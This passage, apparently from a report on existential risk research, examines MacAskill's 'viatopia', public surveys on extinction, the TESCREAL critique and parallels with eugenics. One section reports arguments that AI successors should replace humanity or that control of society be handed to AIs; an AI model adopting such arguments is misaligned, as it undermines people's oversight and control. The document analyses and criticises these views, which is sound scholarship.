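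MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 0.8 for S, the probability of survival, and 0.1 for F, the value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Removing the risk to survival adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Perfecting the futures in which we survive adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. He concludes only that the two tasks are of roughly similar priority, because the second is probably harder to make progress on.

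The comparison depends heavily on F, which is a value judgement as well as a forecast. MacAskill thinks a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's without its worst flaws, might fall far short of the best that people could achieve. Someone content with that society might set F at 0.9. With the same chance of survival, removing the risk would then add 18 per cent, more than twice the 8 per cent added by perfecting the future.

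MacAskill also says that people have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He can believe this and still expect most futures to fall short, just as a beginner at chess can know that better moves exist without being able to find them. The comparison is limited, though, because people don't agree on what makes a future good the way chess players agree on what counts as winning.

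MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the Long Reflection as one possible version of this state. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but can climb to higher ground and look around. To describe that higher ground, he borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's provisional list of such goods for a whole society includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He would also keep a wide variety of futures possible.

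### Which options should stay open?

MacAskill's wish to keep many futures possible faces the same objection as Bostrom's advice to keep options open, which is that some options exclude others. A government can't both allow the research that leads to posthumans and prevent it. Anyone who promises to keep options open therefore has to decide which of them matter. MacAskill already makes some of these decisions in his list, which includes growing technological capability. A community that wants to live by farming and simple crafts may regard that growth as a threat.

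There is a good case for postponing the choice of a long-term future, even if postponement isn't neutral. People with opposed aims can agree that they would rather argue than fight, and that they want to survive. A summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports MacAskill's comparison of this approach to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The delegates fixed a way of making decisions that allowed for experiments, rather than one final result. If a process like that favours the wrong options, later generations can correct it, but they can't reverse an extinction or overthrow a truly permanent regime.

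The reply is persuasive as long as the people who lose out have a real chance to correct the outcome. The American example is less reassuring, because slavery was abolished through the Constitution's amendment procedure only after a civil war, and the people enslaved in 1787 had no vote on that procedure. A reflection lasting centuries would likewise favour whoever decided at the start who could take part and which changes had to wait.

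### Could AI successors acceptably replace humanity?

The disagreement over aims is sharpest when the proposed future contains no human beings. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to replace biological humans with digital copies of human minds or with separate AI systems. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A person who counts posthumans as part of humanity can campaign against "human extinction" while caring only about final extinction, and will be misunderstood by listeners who take the phrase to mean the death of their own species.

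Some of the people Torres criticises state their position plainly. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that resources are finite, and that artificial creatures could one day use them to live better lives than humans could. He concludes that people should then "engineer our extinction" for the sake of those creatures. Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to build a "Worthy Successor", with more capability and moral value than all of humanity, and organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession".

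Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a more conditional view. He said he would sacrifice humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create godlike beings who cared about one another and enjoyed life. According to Torres's later article, Yudkowsky denied that this is the choice people face. He also told the scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better."

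Torres's quotations support the charge against Shiller and Faggella, but the charge against some others is weaker. Torres includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the digital eugenicists because Altman signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. A wish to survive in digital form doesn't imply that everyone else should disappear. Torres also accuses the investor Peter Thiel of wanting to replace the human species. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, then said yes.

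*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, separates two reasons for accepting the replacement of humans by AI. Accelerationists think evolution favours greater intelligence and that humans should give way to it. Utilitarians care about total wellbeing, and may conclude that a universe full of blissful AIs would be better than one with people in it. Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger because their view sounds kind and has more support among the leaders of AI companies. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5 per cent of AI professionals accept human extinction for the first reason and about 10 per cent accept it because they think AI would be morally superior. One person's estimates are weak evidence of how common either view is.

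Hendrycks grants that the utilitarians he names may not want anyone to die out. He fears what they might do if voters chose to keep humans in charge and the utilitarians thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence consists of marriages, shared houses and past jobs that link AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Such ties help explain how ideas spread, but they don't show what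 anyone would do if voters limited AI.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's article, commenters replied that utilitarians can have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. One also complained that Hendrycks rejected impartial concern for everyone because he disliked its conclusion, when the same principle would have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Critics asked whether this would also justify favouring one's own sex or nation.

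Evidence could settle part of this dispute. If machines can't have experiences, Shiller's argument fails, because no creature would benefit. If they can, Torres and Shiller would still disagree, since Torres values the human species for its own sake and Shiller values good lives whoever lives them. Hendrycks argues that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future without their consent, an objection that would hold even if the group were right about machine happiness. But he wants the government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. This raises the same question of authority, because officials would have to decide which moral philosophies were too dangerous for an AI developer to hold.

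### What the public says

Surveys can show whether specialists' values are widely shared, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how bad people thought it was. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

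Someone who cares mainly about the deaths will see a greater difference between nobody dying and 80 per cent of people dying than between 80 and 100 per cent, while someone who cares mainly about the lost future will find the second difference greater and so regard extinction as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues put five versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

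| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The increases were statistically significant in both countries, except the one for the version about infertility in the American sample, which fell just short of the usual threshold. The utopia version described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. It more than tripled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But participants had to accept that the future would be wonderful, so their answers don't show whether they expected such a future or would want one full of posthumans.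 By contrast, people who worked on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also found that answers depended on the question's wording. In samples of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 people in China, 66 to 70 per cent said extinction within a century would be bad, and 6 to 9 per cent said it would be good. In the smaller American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when people in the larger American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

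Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, while median estimates of the actual risk were 5 and 15 per cent. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but hardly affected how participants would divide resources between extinction and other problems. The threshold people give in a survey is therefore a poor guide to the priorities they would choose.

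Polls about AI need the same care. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 per cent (with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points) wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Participants who rated reasons against developing advanced AI gave most support to those about extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. The question makes a pause easier to support by including the condition "proven safe" without mentioning what people would give up while they waited.

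In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6 per cent agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone could think that creating AI isn't wrong and still want a pause.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is a harsh reading of this gap, since voters could name only two issues and may doubt that their vote would reduce the risk.

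Fewer than one American adult in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Adelstein's proposal to hand over control of society would therefore face a sceptical public. He would need to persuade people before acting for them, even though their opposition doesn't prove him wrong. Respondents to the Wisconsin survey also said, on average, that 57 per cent of the attention in policy debates should go to science and 42 per cent to public values.

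### The disability critique

MacAskill takes from Rawls a list of individual primary goods that includes health and intelligence. Galton had listed health and ability among the qualities that nearly everyone wanted. Disability scholars object that such lists can lead people to see some lives as defects to be removed in the future. In *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), Rua Williams argues that "eugenic logics" still influence which problems AI developers try to solve. Williams uses the term for habits of thought that separate worthy from unworthy lives by disability, race, class, gender and sexuality. Williams objects to automation that managers impose and that devalues workers and their skills, not to new technology in general.

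Torres quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that clearly illustrates the critics' concern. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared an ordinary child to "a very crippled child". The comparison makes disability the standard example of a life that parents should avoid creating. It also implies that almost everyone alive today is disabled, because the standard of a normal life rises with the available technology.

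*The toxic ideology of longtermism* describes a case where a list of useful traits led directly to a ranking of people. A longtermist argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future because people there were generally more innovative and productive. By the same reasoning, a person whose disability kept them out of paid work would count for less.

Defenders of better health and wider abilities reply that neither requires anyone to rank people. Steinbock made this reply about folic acid. In his conversation with Fitch, Ord gave the invention of anaesthetics and painkillers as his example of progress. A surgeon can give these drugs without thinking less of people in pain. A town that adds ramps and captions enables its residents to do more and lets them choose whether to use either.

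The reply is convincing when people choose a benefit for themselves. It is less convincing when someone describes an ideal population that no longer includes certain kinds of people, because no patient exists to accept or refuse. Yudkowsky himself drew the same line. He saw a case for letting a living person take eternal youth and decline "brain upgrades", but he doubted that parents should be free to have a child without the upgrades. Many deaf people regard deafness as part of a culture with its own languages, and would reject a future in which every child could hear. Anyone who lists "health" as a universal good would have to say whether it includes hearing, and deaf and hearing people could reasonably disagree.

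## How far does the comparison between eugenics and existential risk research hold?

Disability scholars say that lists of desirable human traits resemble eugenics. Other critics extend the comparison to existential risk research as a whole. They often combine the claim that today's researchers inherited their ideas from eugenicists with the claim that these researchers reason and seek influence in similar ways to eugenicists. Either claim could be true without the other, because people who had never heard of Galton could repeat his mistakes, and his own students could have corrected them.

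### What descent can show

Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Ronald Fisher campaigned for eugenics while developing methods that statisticians still use, but his views do not make the results of a drug trial that uses those methods wrong.

Warnings about nuclear war are a closer example, because existential risk research partly grew out of them. Beard and Torres describe how scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the consequences of their work. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". H. J. Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, helped to write it. Muller feared genetic decline and Russell had been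 a critic of eugenics, but whether their warning was true depended on the effects of hydrogen bombs, not on their views about breeding.

Where a belief came from still matters when people accept it mainly because earlier writers passed it on. If those writers had poor reasons, the belief needs new evidence. Beard and Torres mention two early books on environmental collapse, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, which warned about soil erosion and pollution but were also full of racial prejudice. A reader can keep the books' findings about soil and reject their assumptions about whose survival mattered, but only after noticing those assumptions.

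Harper makes a similar argument about histories of extinction. He criticises *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan's account of how people came to realise that humanity could die out. Moynihan discusses Haldane and other writers with eugenic ideas, and recommends "the path of bioenhancement" near the end, but the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. Harper calls the omission intentional, which the book alone can't prove. His main, more modest conclusion is that preventing extinction is a laudable aim, but that nobody can take it seriously without facing its history, because many early eugenicists had noble aims too.

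### From Julian Huxley to transhumanism

The most direct link between eugenics and existential risk research is Julian Huxley. In 1934 he wrote that "man can become the conscious trustee of Evolution", and two years later he warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes how Huxley combined eugenics with ideas of human rights after the Second World War and presented the result, "evolutionary humanism", as a new secular religion. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, according to notes by Globaia on the history of the idea. Huxley continued to support eugenics alongside these ideas, and was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

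Only a few steps connect Huxley to Bostrom, and they are fairly well documented. Kellis writes that Huxley's evolutionary humanism developed into the transhumanist movement in the late twentieth century. Bostrom belonged to that movement when he defined existential risk in 2002, and his definition counted it as a catastrophe if people never became posthuman.

It doesn't lead to the whole field, however. Beard and Torres divide existential risk research into three waves, which overlap and share many members. Only the first was explicitly transhumanist. The second grew out of longtermism, and the third out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Kellis also describes a separate medical tradition. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War argued, without appealing to eugenics, that doctors had a social responsibility to prevent a global catastrophe.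 But the medical and eugenic traditions sometimes overlapped. C. P. Blacker, a doctor and colleague of Huxley's, wanted eugenics to produce more intelligent people to manage the nuclear arms race.

### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the broadest case that existential risk research descends from eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (which expects machines to surpass human intelligence suddenly), cosmism (which hopes that intelligent life will spread through space), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

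Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first, which Galton started, needed many generations to change a population. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. They argue that the seven movements belong to this second wave because the movements share roots and members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, contain discriminatory attitudes such as a preoccupation with IQ, and have wealthy supporters.

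The paper criticizes the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could take on practically any task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, states the central claim that the values behind much of this goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". Gebru and Torres add that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system without a defined purpose, and that talk of future extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for present harm. Those objections don't depend on the history; for example, a system meant for every task is hard to test wherever its builders' values came from.

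The case that these movements descend from eugenics is strong for transhumanism and weaker for those later in the TESCREAL acronym. *Against TESCREALISM*, a reply by a supporter of effective altruism, says that effective altruism traces its roots to MacAskill and Ord, not to eugenics. It also objects that an argument that could discredit anything proves too much. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the seven movements as a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the label is informative. Gebru and Torres can show that the same people appear in several of the movements. But effective altruists who pay for malaria nets may have little in common with extropians beyond a few acquaintances, and a company can also want to build powerful AI because it expects to make money.

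James Hughes, a sociologist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh reject the acronym from a left-wing position. They discussed it in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) and argued for a different kind of futurism. In *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes recalls that his surveys of the association's members found about 40 per cent on the left, 20 per cent who were libertarians, and 1 or 2 per cent on the far right. He adds that the movement has changed significantly since then, partly because billionaires began to fund it. The surveys are good evidence against describing transhumanism as a far-right movement, but weaker evidence against a link with eugenics, which also had many left-wing supporters, including Huxley.

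### Bostrom on dysgenic pressures

The old forecast of decline appears most clearly in a short passage of Bostrom's 2002 paper, under the heading "'Dysgenic' pressures". Bostrom wrote that advanced society might depend on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If this continued for long enough, he wrote, humanity might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species".

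He then gave several reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen sharply over the previous century, although researchers hadn't settled whether the rise reflected real gains in important abilities. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. He also thought human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" before it had any significant effect. Finally, he considered sudden extinction much more likely than this whole class of outcomes, in which people survive but never become posthuman.

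These qualifications separate Bostrom from Cattell, who expected a rapid decline. But they concern the speed of the decline, not the judgement that a more fertile and less intellectual species would be a failure. Like the eugenicists, Bostrom also assumed, without offering evidence, that civilisation depends on the proportion of talented people. His second reason for reassurance was a liberal eugenic remedy, in which parents would make the choices.

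In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres quotes the warning without the qualifications that follow it, and suggests that the phrase "in some places" alludes to race, though the passage doesn't mention race. Torres has better evidence in a 2017 book chapter, in which Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white Americans. Citing a paper for one finding doesn't imply agreement with the rest of it, but studies that old were weak evidence for a claim about modern societies. Kolk and Barclay's research on Swedish men found the opposite pattern.

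Torres also revealed an email that Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. In it, he said he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how he thought others would hear such a statement. Bostrom published an apology in 2023, after learning that the email might become public. He called his use of the slur "repulsive", and wrote that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Sandberg said the email didn't represent the views or behaviour of the man he had known for 25 years.

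Torres objected, fairly, that Bostrom had apologised for his language without clearly withdrawing the claim. The email is a reason to look closely at what Bostrom has written about intelligence and human worth, but it is not evidence about how likely an engineered pandemic is, or about the motives of researchers who joined the field decades later.

### How the two fields work

Whatever the field's origins, existential risk researchers could still resemble eugenicists in how they reach conclusions and get people to act on them. The table lists six features.

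| Feature | Eugenics | Existential risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | A fall in the population's "quality" | Extinction, or the loss of most of the future's value |
| When anyone could check | After a generation or more | Often never, since nobody would survive an extinction |
| Experts | Biologists, statisticians and doctors, with large public societies behind them | At first a small group of researchers, many of them at Oxford |
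| Money | The Harriman fortune, then the Carnegie Institution | A few technology billionaires |
| Access to government | Testimony, model laws and official committees | Public warnings, and donors with political connections |
| Who pays for action | Mostly poor and disabled people in institutions | Depends on the measure |

The outcomes that concern eugenics and existential risk research both depend on value judgements, but extinction is also a physical event. People with very different values could agree on whether it had happened, whereas Goddard and a neighbour of the Kallikaks might not have agreed on who was feeble-minded.

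Existential risk researchers are less able than eugenicists were to learn from their mistakes. Cattell could retest Leicester's schoolchildren and see that his forecast had failed. Bostrom pointed out that trial and error is useless against an existential catastrophe, because there would be no chance to learn from the first error. A researcher who has predicted extinction can explain every year of survival as luck. Researchers can test parts of a forecast, such as how fast a virus spreads or whether an AI system evades its controls, but not the final step from a disaster to the end of humanity.

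Most new fields start with a small group of experts, which isn't a fault in itself. The danger is that the same few people define the outcome, estimate its probability and recommend what to do, as Laughlin did with the "socially inadequate". Their agreement can also mislead. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom reported that people who had examined the subject typically put existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. But someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to spend a career on it, so this group probably leans towards high estimates.

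Harper documents how concentrated the funding was. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded research centres in both Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave generously to others. Elon Musk gave millions to the same two centres and sat on their advisory boards. The Open Philanthropy Project, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped run, pledged more than $15 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. A single large funder can also act as a check, as when the Carnegie Institution reviewed the Eugenics Record Office and closed it. But that took more than twenty years, and the institution could close the office only because it didn't share Laughlin's commitment to eugenics.

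Access to government is harder to compare. Laughlin worked directly for a congressional committee. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Tribune, 2025), Torres points to powerful individuals such as Musk, who ran the American government's cost-cutting office DOGE, and Vice President JD Vance, who has called the investor Peter Thiel his mentor. These connections show that people close to the movements have had power, but not that a warning about extinction changed any law. Cutting government spending has no obvious connection to such warnings.

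The warnings have also spread well beyond specialists. Kellis introduces an issue of a medical journal on human extinction and asks whether doctors have special obligations to ensure humanity's survival. Jain's 2026 poll found fear of extinction by AI among American voters. In the same year, Hendrycks asked the government to act against people in AI companies who might accept human extinction.

### Physical evidence and shared danger

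Some claims about existential threats rest on a kind of evidence that eugenicists never had. Bostrom cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers can check such figures against craters and telescope surveys without judging anyone's worth. Bostrom also described how Australian researchers, who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The experiment shows that a laboratory can make a disease deadlier by mistake, though it doesn't show that a human virus could cause extinction.

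However, the best evidence is for the smallest risks. An object would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres across to cause extinction, so the chance of such an impact is well below 1 in 5,000 per century. The typical estimate of total existential risk, 10 to 20 per cent, is at least 500 times that figure. Bostrom acknowledged that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement, and that most of the risk may come from "rather speculative scenarios" with no precise probabilities. Reliable asteroid counts don't make forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet any more credible.

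Existential risk researchers want to protect everyone, whereas eugenicists wanted some families to die out. Harper quotes Charles Bond, a doctor who gave the Galton Lecture in 1928: "We ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race." When critics call longtermism racist, its defenders reply that extinction would kill people of every race, most of them not white.

This is a strong reply to the charge that the goal itself is racist, but a less complete defence of the methods, because humanity can survive while most people die. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years as an "endurable" risk, since humanity could recover from it, though he said it would be extremely horrible and persecuted groups might not survive. But a programme designed only to prevent existential catastrophe could succeed by saving a few thousand people in shelters. Current Affairs'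 *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) quotes the investor Reid Hoffman's report that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker.

Kellis raises a related concern, drawing on the researcher Mollie Gleiberman. Transhumanists can campaign against nuclear war so that posthumans can one day settle space, while humanitarian doctors campaign against it so that vulnerable people don't die. They need not argue about their reasons until money runs short, when a doctor may consider a vaccine for a disease of poor countries urgent and someone who cares mainly about the next billion years may consider it minor. Some effective altruists have moved their donations from global health to the long-term future. A longtermist would answer that people in later centuries, including poor people, have an equal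 claim to help.

The most important difference is that existential risk research doesn't treat a class of people as the threat. Eugenicists saw Carrie Buck herself as the danger, and nothing she did could have changed that. Existential risk researchers study threats such as asteroids and dangerous viruses, and a laboratory can handle a virus more safely or stop using it. But researchers do name some people as dangerous. Bostrom's examples include terrorists, "rogue nations", hate groups and "lone psychopaths". These labels concern what people might do with a weapon rather than what children they might have, so they are easier to test. Officials still have to decide who belongs to a hate group, though, and they can be wrong. If anyone might be a lone psychopath, officials may also want to watch everyone.

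### Very large stakes

Eugenicists warned of the fall of a civilisation, but Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a vastly larger loss. He supposed that computers might one day simulate human brains, and estimated that they could support at least 10^54 years of human experience, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

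The number of expected lives is

0.01 × 10^52 = 10^50

The reduction in risk is

10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20

Multiplying the two gives the expected number of lives saved:

10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30

Bostrom's printed answer is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20. His inputs give a result ten billion times larger. A reader pointed out the discrepancy in a forum discussion, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed it.

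The error makes Bostrom's argument look weaker than his assumptions imply, so correcting it doesn't refute him. But the correction shows how little the exact figure matters to his conclusion. An engineer who miscalculated the load on a bridge by a factor of ten billion would have to start again, whereas both of these figures support the same advice because both are far greater than the number of people alive.

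The sum also assumes that humanity will last long enough to have so many descendants. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century people survive has a value of v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 1 in 6, Ord's figure for existential risk this century, the future is worth 5v. Removing all of this century's risk would guarantee one century and leave later prospects unchanged, for a total of v + 5v = 6v. The gain is v, the value of a single century, and would be the same for any other r.

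The stakes are astronomical only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this once humanity reaches technological maturity. People would live on many planets, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help foresee trouble. These reasons are plausible, but they are forecasts about a civilisation that nobody has observed, and the estimate of astronomical stakes depends on them.

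### Could the sums justify harming people now?

Critics worry that somebody could use estimates of how many lives are at stake to excuse almost anything. If only the number of lives matters, a policy that kills a million people is worthwhile whenever it reduces the probability of extinction by more than a million divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that would outweigh a million deaths |
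|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10^16 future lives on Earth | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^50 expected lives, from Bostrom's larger estimate | 1 in 10^44 |

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10 billion in the risk of extinction, so no evidence could disprove a leader's claim to have achieved one. Holmes and Priddy relied on the same kind of exaggeration, on a far smaller scale.

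In the *Current Affairs* article, Torres wrote that Bostrom's philosophy "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Harper, who quotes the line, calls the article "rather hyperbolic" and the claim a stretch. He is right that nothing in Bostrom's work recommends genocide. Torres's worry is more reasonable when it concerns people who might borrow the argument later, as others borrowed Galton's ideas when they wrote Virginia's sterilisation law.

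Bostrom did discuss the use of force. In 2002 he imagined that a new technology would soon let small groups destroy all life on Earth, and that one country refused to regulate it. If persuasion failed, he thought other countries would have a responsibility to attack first, and that the need to save humanity would override the usual respect for sovereignty. He required that failing to act carry a high probability of catastrophe and that the attackers use no more force than necessary. He added that they might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility. A high probability is a much stricter test than a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. But he wrote that waiting for proof was "decidedly not an option", so the attackers would be relying on their own forecast.

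Part of the reply to the critics is that atrocities have side effects. Bostrom argued that even saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than for the lives themselves. By the same reasoning, a massacre could easily increase existential risk by causing wars and destroying trust between countries. This gives a longtermist a practical reason not to commit one. It will not satisfy people who object to a massacre mainly because of what it does to the victims, since their deaths count for very little in this calculation.

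Rights offer firmer protection. Bostrom called his rule of prioritising existential risk reduction "at best" a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims. Someone who believes that a state may never kill or sterilise an innocent person for the benefit of others can accept all his figures and still reject such measures. However, many people who believe in rights make exceptions for extreme emergencies, and a forecast of extinction describes the most extreme one possible. For them, the protection depends on how much evidence they require that the emergency is real.

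Moral uncertainty is a further reason for restraint. Someone who is fairly sure that only total welfare matters should admit that they might be mistaken, and that violating rights might be seriously wrong whatever the benefits. But this admission has no effect if they then multiply the probability of each moral theory by the number of lives that matter under it. A theory under which 10^50 lives matter, with only a 1 per cent chance of being true, still adds 10^48 to the total and outweighs any theory under which only living people matter. Moral uncertainty limits such sums only if people treat a possible violation of rights as a limit on what they may do, rather than as another number to add.

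## How can value judgements in claims about the future be kept visible?

Anyone who has to weigh a forecast of catastrophe against people's rights needs to know which outcomes the forecaster considered and why the forecaster judged them bad. Philosophers have proposed several ways to keep these choices visible when researchers define terms, build models and write reports. Eugenic claims are a good test of these proposals because their value judgements are easier to see now than they were at the time.

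### Separating the forecast from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the study of existential risk into four areas.

| Area | Question |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk | What could cause human extinction, and how likely is it? |
| Catastrophic risk | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely is it? |
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad would extinction be, according to different moral views? |
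| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future? |

Cremer and Kemp think the first two areas suit scientific risk analysis and the last two are more philosophical. A scientist could then estimate the chance of extinction without first deciding how bad it would be. The areas would still overlap, because judging whether a measure against a catastrophe is proportionate requires some view of what a good society is. For existential ethics, they suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories reject, which should be easier to agree on than humanity's potential.

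Cattell's forecast that half the population would be "defective" in 300 years combined a scientific claim with an ethical one. The scientific claim was that average test scores would fall by 3 points per generation, which Cattell could check and did. The ethical claim was that a nation with lower scores would be a worse one. Separating the two would have required him to argue for the ethical claim, perhaps by showing what score a person needed to earn a living or bring up children. By using the word "defective", he avoided making that argument. Separation would have been less useful for Goddard's study of the Kallikaks. His fieldworker had diagnosed people partly by their poverty and conduct, so removing the value judgements from "feeble-minded" would have left little to count.

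Ord's estimate of one in six would be split into separate estimates for extinction, unrecoverable collapse and the dystopias he had in mind. Journalists could then correctly report the first as the risk of extinction. But the scheme has no obvious place for the probability of a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, because it isn't extinction and most definitions of a global catastrophe require a large loss of life. Work in existential ethics can show why such a regime would be terrible, but someone still has to estimate how likely it is.

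Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe would be an improvement, even for scientific discussions that discourage evaluative language. She would keep the evaluative concept, use it to pick out the events that matter most, and then study each event in a separate analysis with fewer value judgements. For example, researchers could investigate how a government might use AI to make its rule permanent, and they would not need to say how bad that would be.

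Another argument for a descriptive definition is that people with different values could share it. Greaves replies that this only moves their disagreement. If "existential catastrophe" means extinction, two people can agree on which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are. They can agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible if the term means the loss of most of the future's value, but they may then disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either definition.

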